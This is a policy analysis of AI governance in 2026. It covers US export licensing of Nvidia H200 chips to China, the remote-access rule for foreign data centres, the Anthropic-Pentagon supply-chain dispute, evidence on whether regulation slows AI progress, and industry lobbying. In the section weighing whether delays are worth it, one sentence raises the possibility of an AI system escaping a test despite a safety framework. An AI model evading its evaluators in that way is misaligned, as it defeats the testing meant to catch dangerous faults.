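In November 2026, Mast's committee released the licensing records. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. Tencent was to receive 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. Together they account for 31% of the approved chips, and all four are now on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

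That figure needs qualifying because the Pentagon listed the companies at different times. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* explains that the Pentagon added the other three only briefly in February 2026 and did not restore them until June, after the approvals. Tencent, with 17% of the chips, is therefore the clearest case of one department licensing sales to a company that another had listed. Alibaba had applied for about 950,000 chips, so the licensing department also approved far fewer than it requested.

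*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the approved chips had shipped by May. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia then booked its $2.4 billion of H200 revenue from China in the quarter to October, before halting shipments. A 25% share of that would be $600 million, which is small for the US government and much less than the policy's supporters could have hoped for.

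### Why China held the chips back

By then Beijing was limiting the trade more than Washington was. Lohn (2026) suggested in testimony to a congressional commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, that the Chinese government was promoting domestic chipmakers even if this caused short-term shortages, and that it may fear relying on a foreign supplier that could cut it off in a crisis. Chinese officials have reportedly approved some purchases only if the buyer also bought a minimum share of domestic chips.

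Beijing has only partly blocked the H200. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 in 2026, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. In July officials reportedly told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited quantities for training but should favour Chinese processors for inference. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Rationing imports this way makes sense if Chinese chips are good enough to run finished models but still perform poorly in training.

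The count of 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which comes from two unnamed people, is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all of them, each would have cost $4,000, while even the older H100 sold for $34,000 at its release. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales, or the count is too high.

The Chinese government's caution is raising costs for Chinese companies. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

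Beijing faces the same choice as Washington between spreading its AI technology and keeping it from rivals. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The draft would cover companies that install a restricted model on computers abroad, but not those that serve foreign users over the internet. It would also exempt technology already public through open-source releases. Chinese developers have won many foreign users with free open-weight models, so a stricter rule would have damaged one of the country's main sources of influence in AI.

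### The rule on remote access

The American rule of November 2026 dealt with a three-year-old gap in export controls. In October 2023 BIS had banned exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" based in China, but it did not say whether renting out computing time counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres then multiplied in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, partly to serve Chinese tenants. The gap remained after the Diffusion Rule ended because BIS took 18 months to produce the replacement it had promised.

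The new rule closes this gap by requiring licences for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. Its limit of about 750 H100s is less than half what the Diffusion Rule let a buyer order without a licence. A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use. Companies based in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if their suppliers file monthly reports. They are not exempt from the data-centre requirement, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

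The rule's stated purpose is to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing controls. The timing suggests that politics mattered too, since the rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia over a scandal connected to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing chips to China. BIS also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. WilmerHale reads the wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

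American cloud companies gained an advantage in South-East Asia because they can import chips there without the licence that local rivals need. An analyst quoted in Mint's *People react to US AI chip curbs that threaten data centre boom* expected Malaysian sites that serve the American giants to cope better than those that depend on Chinese tenants. American developers who rent chips may gain too. Leon reports in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* that rental prices for Nvidia's B300 fell about 7% in a month as Asian operators looked for American customers. Online retailers and social media companies kept access for systems that only recommend products or content.

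Malaysia probably has the most to lose, because it has benefited most from the region's data-centre boom. According to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), Nvidia had lobbied against the rule, arguing that it would backfire on the United States. Once the rule took effect, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. Chip sellers went further than the law required and refused to supply any cloud company that rented capacity to Chinese clients. Previously they had turned away only companies that rented more than half their capacity to such clients.

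The rule may still be vulnerable in court. BIS had long advised that supplying computing power was a service outside its export regulations, since the customer receives no hardware or software. It had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear authority, but Congress has not. The rule also leaves a practical gap, because Chinese companies can still rent data centres inside the United States, according to analysts cited in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. American officials can inspect a data centre in Virginia much more easily than one in Johor, which may make this gap less serious.

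### Do chip sales make China dependent or arm it?

People who favour selling chips to China argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Developers write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving it to other chips takes time and money. With each Nvidia sale, Huawei also loses some revenue and a customer who would have found faults in its products. As long as China needs American chips, Washington can threaten to withhold them.

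Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips, as the prices and orders above show, but China will come to depend on them only if Beijing allows it. Tang and Tran conclude that the H200 policy does not appear to be altering China's push to build its own chips, and expect the imports to be a stopgap while domestic production grows. Even David Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. Using export controls as leverage also weakens that leverage, because a customer who has seen a supplier cut off sales will look for another supplier. Beijing had reason to do so, because Washington had barred Nvidia's best chips from China since 2022 and abruptly restricted the H20 in 2025.

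Opponents say the sales strengthen a military rival. The Democrats Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren pointed out that the 2018 export control law aims to restrict goods that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. They also noted that the Justice Department had called chips like the H200 "integral to modern military applications". John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, disputed that Huawei was catching up. In a letter described in Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, he wrote that Huawei's recent gains came from a chip it had obtained illegally through shell companies, and that its next product, made entirely in China, would probably be worse.

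There is strong evidence that sales would greatly increase China's computing power. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would allow the sale of almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make in 2026. The evidence of military use is weaker. The Pentagon's list identifies companies with alleged ties to the armed forces, but it doesn't show how they use particular chips. Tencent, which runs China's most popular messaging service, could use 150,000 of the chips for civilian purposes.

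Whether imported chips take sales from Huawei depends on whether it is short of customers or manufacturing capacity. Suppose Chinese factories can make 500,000 comparable chips a year, and Chinese companies want another 3.4 million from abroad, the number in the licence applications. Huawei and its domestic rivals can then sell everything they make. If all 879,000 approved chips arrived, China's supply would rise to about 1.4 million, and Huawei would lose no sales. The applicants may have asked for more than they needed, but the approved imports would not displace any Chinese chips unless they had asked for almost four times what they needed.

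This calculation leaves out China's future chip production. Chinese chipmakers might build fewer factories if they expected Nvidia to keep supplying the market. But Beijing can guarantee them customers by restricting imports, and it has been doing so. If the H200s arrive in large numbers, they will probably add more to China's computing power than to its dependence on Nvidia. Few have arrived so far, so neither effect can be large yet.

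Moolenaar had suggested a compromise in July 2025, during the earlier argument over the H20. He proposed allowing sales of chips only slightly better than those China could already produce in quantity, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. Such chips could compete with Huawei's while adding little to what Chinese developers could do. But BIS would need good estimates of Chinese production and would have to raise the limit whenever Huawei's chips improved.

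### The Pentagon as a customer

A government that buys AI may itself resist limits on how it uses the technology. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that normally reflects concern that a foreign enemy might control a supplier.

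Courts have disagreed about the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The rulings concern different laws, so the second did not simply overturn the first. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

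In this dispute, the company was the side seeking restrictions. Anthropic was trying to limit what the Pentagon could do, at the risk of losing it as a customer. The Pentagon's worry is also reasonable up to a point, since no army wants a supplier to be able to change its equipment in the middle of a war. Foreign buyers of American chips similarly worry that Washington might control the hardware remotely. But a developer that gave up all influence over its deployed models would find it harder to correct a dangerous fault.

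### Faster permits for data centres

The permitting law that Trump signed on 3 December 2026 is an example of the government promoting AI companies. It changes how officials review projects under three major environmental laws, shortens the time for legal challenges, limits who can sue and reduces courts' power to block construction. Cloud companies that need electricity for new data centres should benefit, and the technology trade group NetChoice praised the law's clear timelines. Officials said the law could unlock $1.5 trillion of energy investment, and White House economists estimated it could add up to half a percentage point to annual growth. Neenan notes that past growth estimates for other policies have not come true.

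The law also requires operators of new data centres to plan to pay for any extra electricity demand or build their own power supply, because many voters blame data centres for rising bills. Several Democrats sponsored the law, although Jared Huffman, a senior Democrat in the House, warned that it would seriously weaken environmental protection. Both parties can support faster construction more easily than chip exports, because it doesn't require them to decide whether a foreign buyer is a threat.

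### Europe's position

The European Union has few frontier developers, so it has less to lose by regulating them. It also depends largely on American chips, which makes it more vulnerable to American export controls. Under the Diffusion Rule, ten member states, including France and Germany, would have been among the 18 allies with unrestricted access to those chips, while the other 17, including Poland and Portugal, would have faced caps. The European Commission objected that sales to Europe were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

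Europe has also moved to soften its rules to encourage growth. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The proposal did not postpone the safety duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. Companies that use AI in hiring or lending therefore stood to gain more from the delay than OpenAI or Anthropic.

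American policy reversals in either direction cause problems for allies, because a country planning data centres needs to know several years ahead which chips it can buy. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) advises middle powers to be careful about relying on AI systems they do not control, and to spread their digital infrastructure across like-minded states. That would be expensive, and for now most of the alternatives comparable in scale to American cloud companies are Chinese.

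## Does regulation slow AI progress?

Opponents of AI regulation argue that frontier AI moves too quickly for ordinary law-making. A leading model may stay ahead of its rivals for only a few months, so a three-month wait matters much more than it would for a bridge. Developers also use each model to help build the next, so one delay can hold up everything that follows. Each rule may seem a small burden, but rules pile up and legislators seldom repeal them. Opponents add that the losses are hard to see, because nobody can name the drug that an earlier model would have helped to find, and that Chinese developers do not have to wait.

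The Trump administration has built much of its AI policy on the argument that regulation slows AI progress. Its AI Action Plan called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation", according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. In December 2025 an executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper critical of this approach, argues that the case for sacrificing safety to speed fails unless regulation necessarily imposes crippling burdens. That goes too far, because even a modest burden could matter in a close race. The size of the burden is therefore important, and so is what it slows.

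Regulation can slow AI research, so that developers take longer to learn how to build better models. It can also delay the release of a model that already exists, or slow adoption, so that hospitals and banks take longer to use a model already on sale. Claims about military strength and the race with China are mainly about research, while claims about economic growth depend much more on adoption. A privacy law that keeps a chatbot out of Germany for two months may leave German users worse off without slowing research at a laboratory in California.

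### How a rule could slow a developer

Compliance slows frontier research only if it takes money or staff that a developer cannot easily replace. Staff are probably scarcer. A large developer can find another $10 million quickly, but few researchers know how to test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and paperwork takes time away from their research.

A rule delays a release only if the developer has to wait longer than it would have chosen to. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not require them to get permission before releasing a model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers, before beginning a model's initial training, to have safety protocols and the ability to shut the model down completely,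 according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Those requirements could have slowed research as well as release.

Delaying a model's release can be expensive even when research continues. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). If a new model would raise that revenue by a fifth, releasing it a month late would cost the company about $1.1 billion in sales, roughly a third of what it spends on compute in a month. A developer that lost this much might have to train its next model later.

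Legal uncertainty causes delay when the possible penalty is large. The heaviest fines under the EU AI Act are €35 million or 7% of global revenue, as *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) notes, though the ceiling for developers of general-purpose models is 3%. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue at its latest quarterly pace would be about $2 billion. The European Commission has acknowledged that missing technical standards and late appointments of national authorities could raise compliance costs and slow innovation. Companies have less to fear in California, where SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same limit for a first violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

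Differing state laws would slow developers if the laws conflicted or each required separate work, but so far there is little sign of this for frontier models. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that the California and New York laws use the same compute threshold and reserve their heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days, so a developer that meets the shorter deadline satisfies both. Illinois requires independent audits, but a developer can show the same audit to every state. The problem could grow, because states disagree about definitions and have introduced hundreds of other AI bills on a wide range of subjects, though many of these would affect companies that use AI more than companies that train it.

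Relocating would help companies only if the law depended on where they worked. The RAISE Act covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in New York, so a developer that moved its office to Texas or Dubai would still be covered unless it also gave up its customers in New York. Individual researchers can move more easily, but pay, colleagues or a visa gives them a much stronger reason to move than their employer's duty to publish a safety plan.

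Regulation would end the United States' lead over China only if it slowed American research more than Chinese research for long enough to close the gap. Suppose American developers are 12 months ahead and a rule slows their research by 5%, while Chinese developers advance at the pace the Americans would otherwise have kept. The lead shrinks by 0.6 months a year and lasts 20 years. If the rule slows American research by 20%, the lead lasts five years. Real progress is less regular. A lead also matters more if AI systems begin to improve themselves, and slowing American developers may slow Chinese developers too, because they learn from American models. Still, the calculation suggests that someone who opposes a rule for fear of losing to China needs evidence that it would slow research a lot. Evidence that it would delay a product launch is not enough.

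### Evidence from other industries

French labour law becomes much stricter when a company reaches 50 employees. The company must then set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used this threshold in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* to measure how regulation affects invention. They studied 182,347 firms, most of them small, between 1994 and 2007. Larger firms were generally more likely to file patents, but the share of firms filing them dropped suddenly just below 50 employees.

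That dip could have other causes, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at manufacturers whose export markets had grown. When a firm's market grew by 10%, its patents typically rose by about 1.1%, but firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less. Those firms seem to have avoided growing enough to fall under the stricter rules. Using a model fitted to the data, the researchers estimated that the rules acted like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduced innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

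This is good evidence that regulation can discourage invention even when it bans nothing, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect on OpenAI or Google. The American state laws also have a threshold, $500 million in revenue, and a developer just below it might hesitate to grow. But Anthropic takes in that much in less than three days. The French rules also reduced only incremental patents. Firms filed as many radical ones as before, perhaps because a firm that was going to cross the threshold wanted an invention big enough to justify it. By contrast, Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, whom Aghion and colleagues cite, found that employment protection laws increased innovation in American states.

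Some of the largest measured effects come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new app launches fell by 47.2%. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

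Most of the apps that left had few users. Developers know what their existing apps earn, so they can withdraw those that don't justify the cost of compliance. The missing new apps were a more serious loss, because nobody can predict which will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year or so of launch fell nearly as much as the number of launches. Janßen and colleagues estimated that in the long run the law would reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%, not counting the value of better privacy. However, GDPR covers any app that handles Europeans' data, wherever its developer is based. This left few unaffected apps to compare with, so some of the decline may have had other causes.

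A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model will not abandon it over a compliance bill of a few million. The app study therefore reveals little about frontier research. It is much more relevant to the small companies that build products on frontier models. If they had to meet rules as burdensome as GDPR, many might never start, and AI adoption would slow.

Investors also reacted to GDPR. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports that monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. The fall was about 31% for ventures that relied heavily on data. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, so an American boom is less likely to explain the gap. However, the data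 end within a year of the law taking effect, and the decline was greatest in the first six months.

Foreign investors may have been especially cautious. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) compared industries that depend more and less on data, on both sides of the Atlantic. In the European industries that depend more on data, funding rounds with American investors but no European ones fell by 19.2% relative to the other industries. A strict AI law might similarly make it harder for a young developer to raise money abroad. It would matter less to Google, which can pay for research from its own profits.

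These results do not show that GDPR is the main reason for Europe's weakness in technology. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who gives more weight to fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* also argues that the barriers to European AI go beyond regulation. Both could be right without contradicting the venture studies, because Europe was behind the United States long before 2018 and GDPR could have widened the existing gap.

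### Can regulation prompt innovation?

Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that some rules, such as environmental rules, can lead companies to innovate. This became known as the Porter hypothesis. For example, a factory that has to reduce pollution may discover that it was wasting raw materials. In the strongest version of the hypothesis, the savings exceed the cost of compliance.

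Studies of environmental regulation support the modest claim, that regulation leads companies to do more research, better than the strong one, that the gains from this research cover the cost of the regulation. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer, in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (1997), found that American manufacturing industries spent more on research after their pollution-control costs rose, but found little evidence that they also produced more patents. Paul Lanoie and colleagues, in *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance* (2011), used a survey of about 4,200 facilities in seven industrial countries and found that facilities under stricter policy did more environmental research, but that the gains did not cover the cost of the policy. Flexible rules, which set a goal and let companies choose how to meet it, had a somewhat better record than rules that prescribed a technology.

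Regulation can also redirect innovation towards avoiding the rule. Aghion and colleagues found that the French labour rules shifted patents towards automation, which lets a firm grow without hiring.

AI safety rules would probably lead to more research on testing and monitoring models, since developers would need both to comply. It is less certain whether this research would make the models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer, is an encouraging precedent. Researchers interested in safety did much of the early work on it, and it later helped turn language models into popular products. This is evidence that safety research can pay off commercially, but because no law prompted the work, it is not evidence that regulation would produce more of it.

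### What AI laws cost

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives an early estimate of what compliance would cost developers of general-purpose models. It covers a European Parliament draft that was stricter than the other versions then under negotiation. It assumes that each model would require five extra staff for at least three months, as well as outside evaluators, technical documentation and a quality management system. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the total came to about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of a €2 billion investment. For a model trained with a hundredth of the compute, it was about €0.8 million, or 1.34% of the investment in that model. The estimate counts only work beyond what developers already did, and The Future Society wanted stricter rules.

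A critic of regulation also estimated a small compliance burden. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) estimated that the RAISE Act would take a frontier developer 1,070 to 2,810 hours in its first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. The method was weak, since Rinehart asked several language models to read the bill and estimate the work. The estimate also covers the June 2025 version of the bill, which included independent audits that New York later dropped. For SB 53, the California Legislature's fiscal analysis lists costs to the state, such as enforcing whistleblower protections, but the RAISE estimate is probably a reasonable guide to what developers spend because the two laws are so similar.

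Official estimates of paperwork can be far too low. In 2024 BIS proposed requiring developers of advanced models to report to it every quarter, which it estimated would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* divides that among 15 companies to get 333 hours each. The article reports that trade associations called the official figure a serious underestimate, and that one technology executive put the annual cost at up to $815,500 per company. Even this would be a tiny expense for a frontier developer.

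*Red Teaming AI Policy* cites higher cost estimates for the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, of up to €400,000 per system and up to 17% of development costs. Many of the companies affected by those rules are small.

The same compliance cost takes up a much larger share of a small firm's spending than a large firm's. At $100.61 an hour, the wage California's economists used for lawyers, Rinehart's upper estimate of 2,810 hours would cost about $283,000. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The hypothetical small firm in the table spends $2 million a year. It would be exempt from the RAISE Act, but if it handled enough personal data, it would have to follow California's privacy rules on risk assessments and automated decisions.

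| Rule | Company | First-year cost | Share of annual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Anthropic | $283,000 | 0.0007% |
| The same, if the estimate is 100 times too low | Anthropic | $28.3 million | 0.07% |
| RAISE Act, if small firms were not exempt | Small firm | $283,000 | 14% |
| California privacy rules, at official wages | Small firm | $28,600 to $39,600 | 1.4% to 2.0% |
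| California privacy rules, at contractors' rates | Small firm | $112,600 to $160,000 | 5.6% to 8.0% |

Anthropic's first-year paperwork cost would equal less than four minutes of its spending on compute, or about six hours if the estimate were 100 times too low. That cannot plausibly slow frontier research. Paperwork costs could put a small firm out of business, which is a good reason to exempt small firms from rules meant for frontier developers.

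The table leaves out senior staff time and the largest potential cost of regulation, which is making a developer change its plans. Retraining a model because a required test revealed a dangerous ability could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, judged even the most demanding parts of the EU's draft code mostly feasible for big companies, but warned that the draft still had problems. Bruegel (2025), a Brussels think tank, called the final code's chapters on transparency and safety easy to comply with, but expected more trouble from copyright.

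Digital regulation is also costly for other businesses. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimates that the Commission's proposed reforms could save companies up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The reforms cover more than AI, and the savings would be spread across the whole economy. Few of those companies train frontier models, so the costs mostly affect AI adoption.

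### Measured effects on releases

The most direct evidence on frontier developers is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these releases, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the corresponding figure for the UK was 7%. The researchers looked for the most likely cause of each of the 68 cases and tentatively attributed 56 to regulation.

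Privacy law was the main obstacle, particularly the question of whether developers could train models on personal data. Meta was affected most, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases, but its duties on general-purpose models were not enforceable until August 2026. Delays became less common over time, and no publicly released models were delayed in the first five months of 2026.

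Even when delays happened, they often affected only part of a release. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, but European developers could build products with the model from the same day as American developers. The UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model.

These figures show that regulation can delay releases, and that the effect on Europe has been real but fairly small. They cannot show whether regulation slowed research. GovAI measured delays relative to the United States, so its data would not show a delay if a rule led a developer to postpone a model everywhere, and would not include a model that a developer never built.

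In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its hacking-capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. The White House briefly considered requiring a government review before such models were released, according to CSIS, but settled in June on a voluntary scheme. Then, on 12 June, the government abruptly barred non-US citizens from using Mythos or the more widely available Fable, and Anthropic withdrew both. GovAI's researchers suggest that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access to AI models than European regulation is.

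Whether regulation slows AI progress depends on the rule. Some rules would slow research, and their supporters say so. Examples are Amodei's proposed speed limits on self-improving AI and American controls on chips for China.

### Is the delay worth it?

Supporters of safety rules often reply that some delay is intended. Delaying a release gives developers time to find faults and others time to prepare. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos meant that selected organisations could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. But Anthropic chose that delay itself, and a developer facing closer competition might not have.

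The value of a delay depends on what people do with the time. Suppose a month's delay costs society $1 billion. It would be worthwhile if testing during that month reduced the probability of a $100 billion accident by more than one percentage point. For an accident that caused $1 billion of damage and no deaths, the delay would at best break even, and only if testing prevented an accident that was otherwise certain. Nobody has reliable estimates of these probabilities, which is a reason to prefer short delays for the most capable models over long ones for every model.

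Another reply is that an accident can slow an industry more than rules would. After two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. OpenAI's pause in training GPT-6 Astra after the Hugging Face break-in probably delayed its research more than SB 53 has.

These examples are suggestive but don't prove the general claim. American utilities were already cancelling nuclear reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, so the accident can't be blamed for the whole decline. Regulators kept the 737 MAX grounded, so that example partly shows how strict regulation becomes after a disaster. A safety rule also avoids these setbacks only if it prevents the accident. Certification did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes, and a published safety framework may not stop an AI system from escaping a test either.

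Common standards might even speed up adoption. If 1,000 hospitals each spend $20,000 checking the same AI system, they spend $20 million in total, while a shared certificate they all trusted might cost $1 million. Developers could save work as well. *The EU’s Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes the choice between preparing safety documents for Europe alone and preparing a version that regulators elsewhere would also accept. The second option is realistic because the state laws and the EU code are similar.

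There is not yet good evidence that AI standards have had this effect. They would help most where buyers hesitate because they cannot judge a system's safety, and much less where the obstacle is price or a lack of trained staff. Standards also have to be ready on time. The Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were not ready.

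## How companies influence AI laws

A company that opposes an AI bill can lobby legislators, work through a trade association, fund election campaigns or offer technical advice. It can also threaten to leave the jurisdiction, or promise to do voluntarily what the bill would require. The public can learn much about the money companies spend from disclosures required by American law, but very little about what the companies asked for or obtained.

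### Lobbying and trade associations

Companies that lobby the federal government must report every quarter what they spent, which subjects they raised and which offices they contacted. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) counts 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026. Four years earlier, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists. The table combines Issue One's figures with later ones from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

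| Company | Federal lobbying in one quarter of 2026 | Quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million | April to June |
| Alphabet | $5.3 million | April to June |
| Microsoft | About $3 million | April to June |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | July to September |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | July to September |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | July to September |

The third-quarter figures were records for all three companies. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from tax law and the other two use the lobbying statute's definition. The older technology companies still spend far more. In 2025 Meta spent over $26 million, Amazon over $17 million and Google over $13 million, according to Business Standard's *Silicon Valley pours out lobbying, cash & flattery to win over Trump* (2026).

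These sums are tiny for the companies. Anthropic's $2.11 million equals about 16 minutes of its revenue in the same quarter. Any of the six could easily spend ten times as much, so a lobbying budget is a poor measure of how much a company cares about a bill.

The filings also don't state what the companies wanted. Anthropic listed the export controls in the AI Overwatch Act, the AI provisions of a child-safety bill and a bill that would make data-centre developers pay for their electricity, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. OpenAI listed safety oversight, copyright and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) rightly warns that naming a bill does not show whether a company supported it, and that spending does not show that the company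 got its way. For example, Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on export controls, but their public positions suggest that they mostly asked for opposite things. Safety campaigner Brendan Steinhauser's view that "all the money" is against regulation is therefore hard to accept.

Trade associations file their own reports. TechNet spent $440,000 in the second quarter and NetChoice spent $60,000. An association can oppose a popular bill without any member having to object in its own name, and outsiders can seldom tell which member asked for the opposition. It is reasonable to infer that the Semiconductor Industry Association's opposition to the Chip Security Act suited Nvidia, but not that Nvidia wrote the association's position.

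### Advice, access and threats to leave

Officials need technical advice, and many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. Some of their advice is public, such as comments on a proposed rule, but much of it is private. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen all sit on the White House's advisory council on AI. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, says that the White House intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety. Sitting on the council shows that members have access to officials, but showing that they influence policy would require knowing what they advised and what officials would have done otherwise.

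Threats to leave are easier to check, because companies usually make them in public. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he took the remark back within days. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote that California's SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. But leaving would not have exempted developers from the bill if they still did business in California, and the same is true of the RAISE Act in New York. Threats to withhold a product are more credible. Meta has released some products late in Europe and others not at all.

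### Money in the 2026 elections

Most of the AI industry's election money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, supports light federal rules that override state laws. Its donors include Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First supports stricter rules and has received money from Anthropic.

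Unlike super PACs, the non-profit behind Public First does not have to name its donors, according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks technology money in politics. Anthropic's share of the funding is therefore uncertain. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given $20 million (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026), while Scripps News attributes half of the $80 million raised to the company (*AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*).

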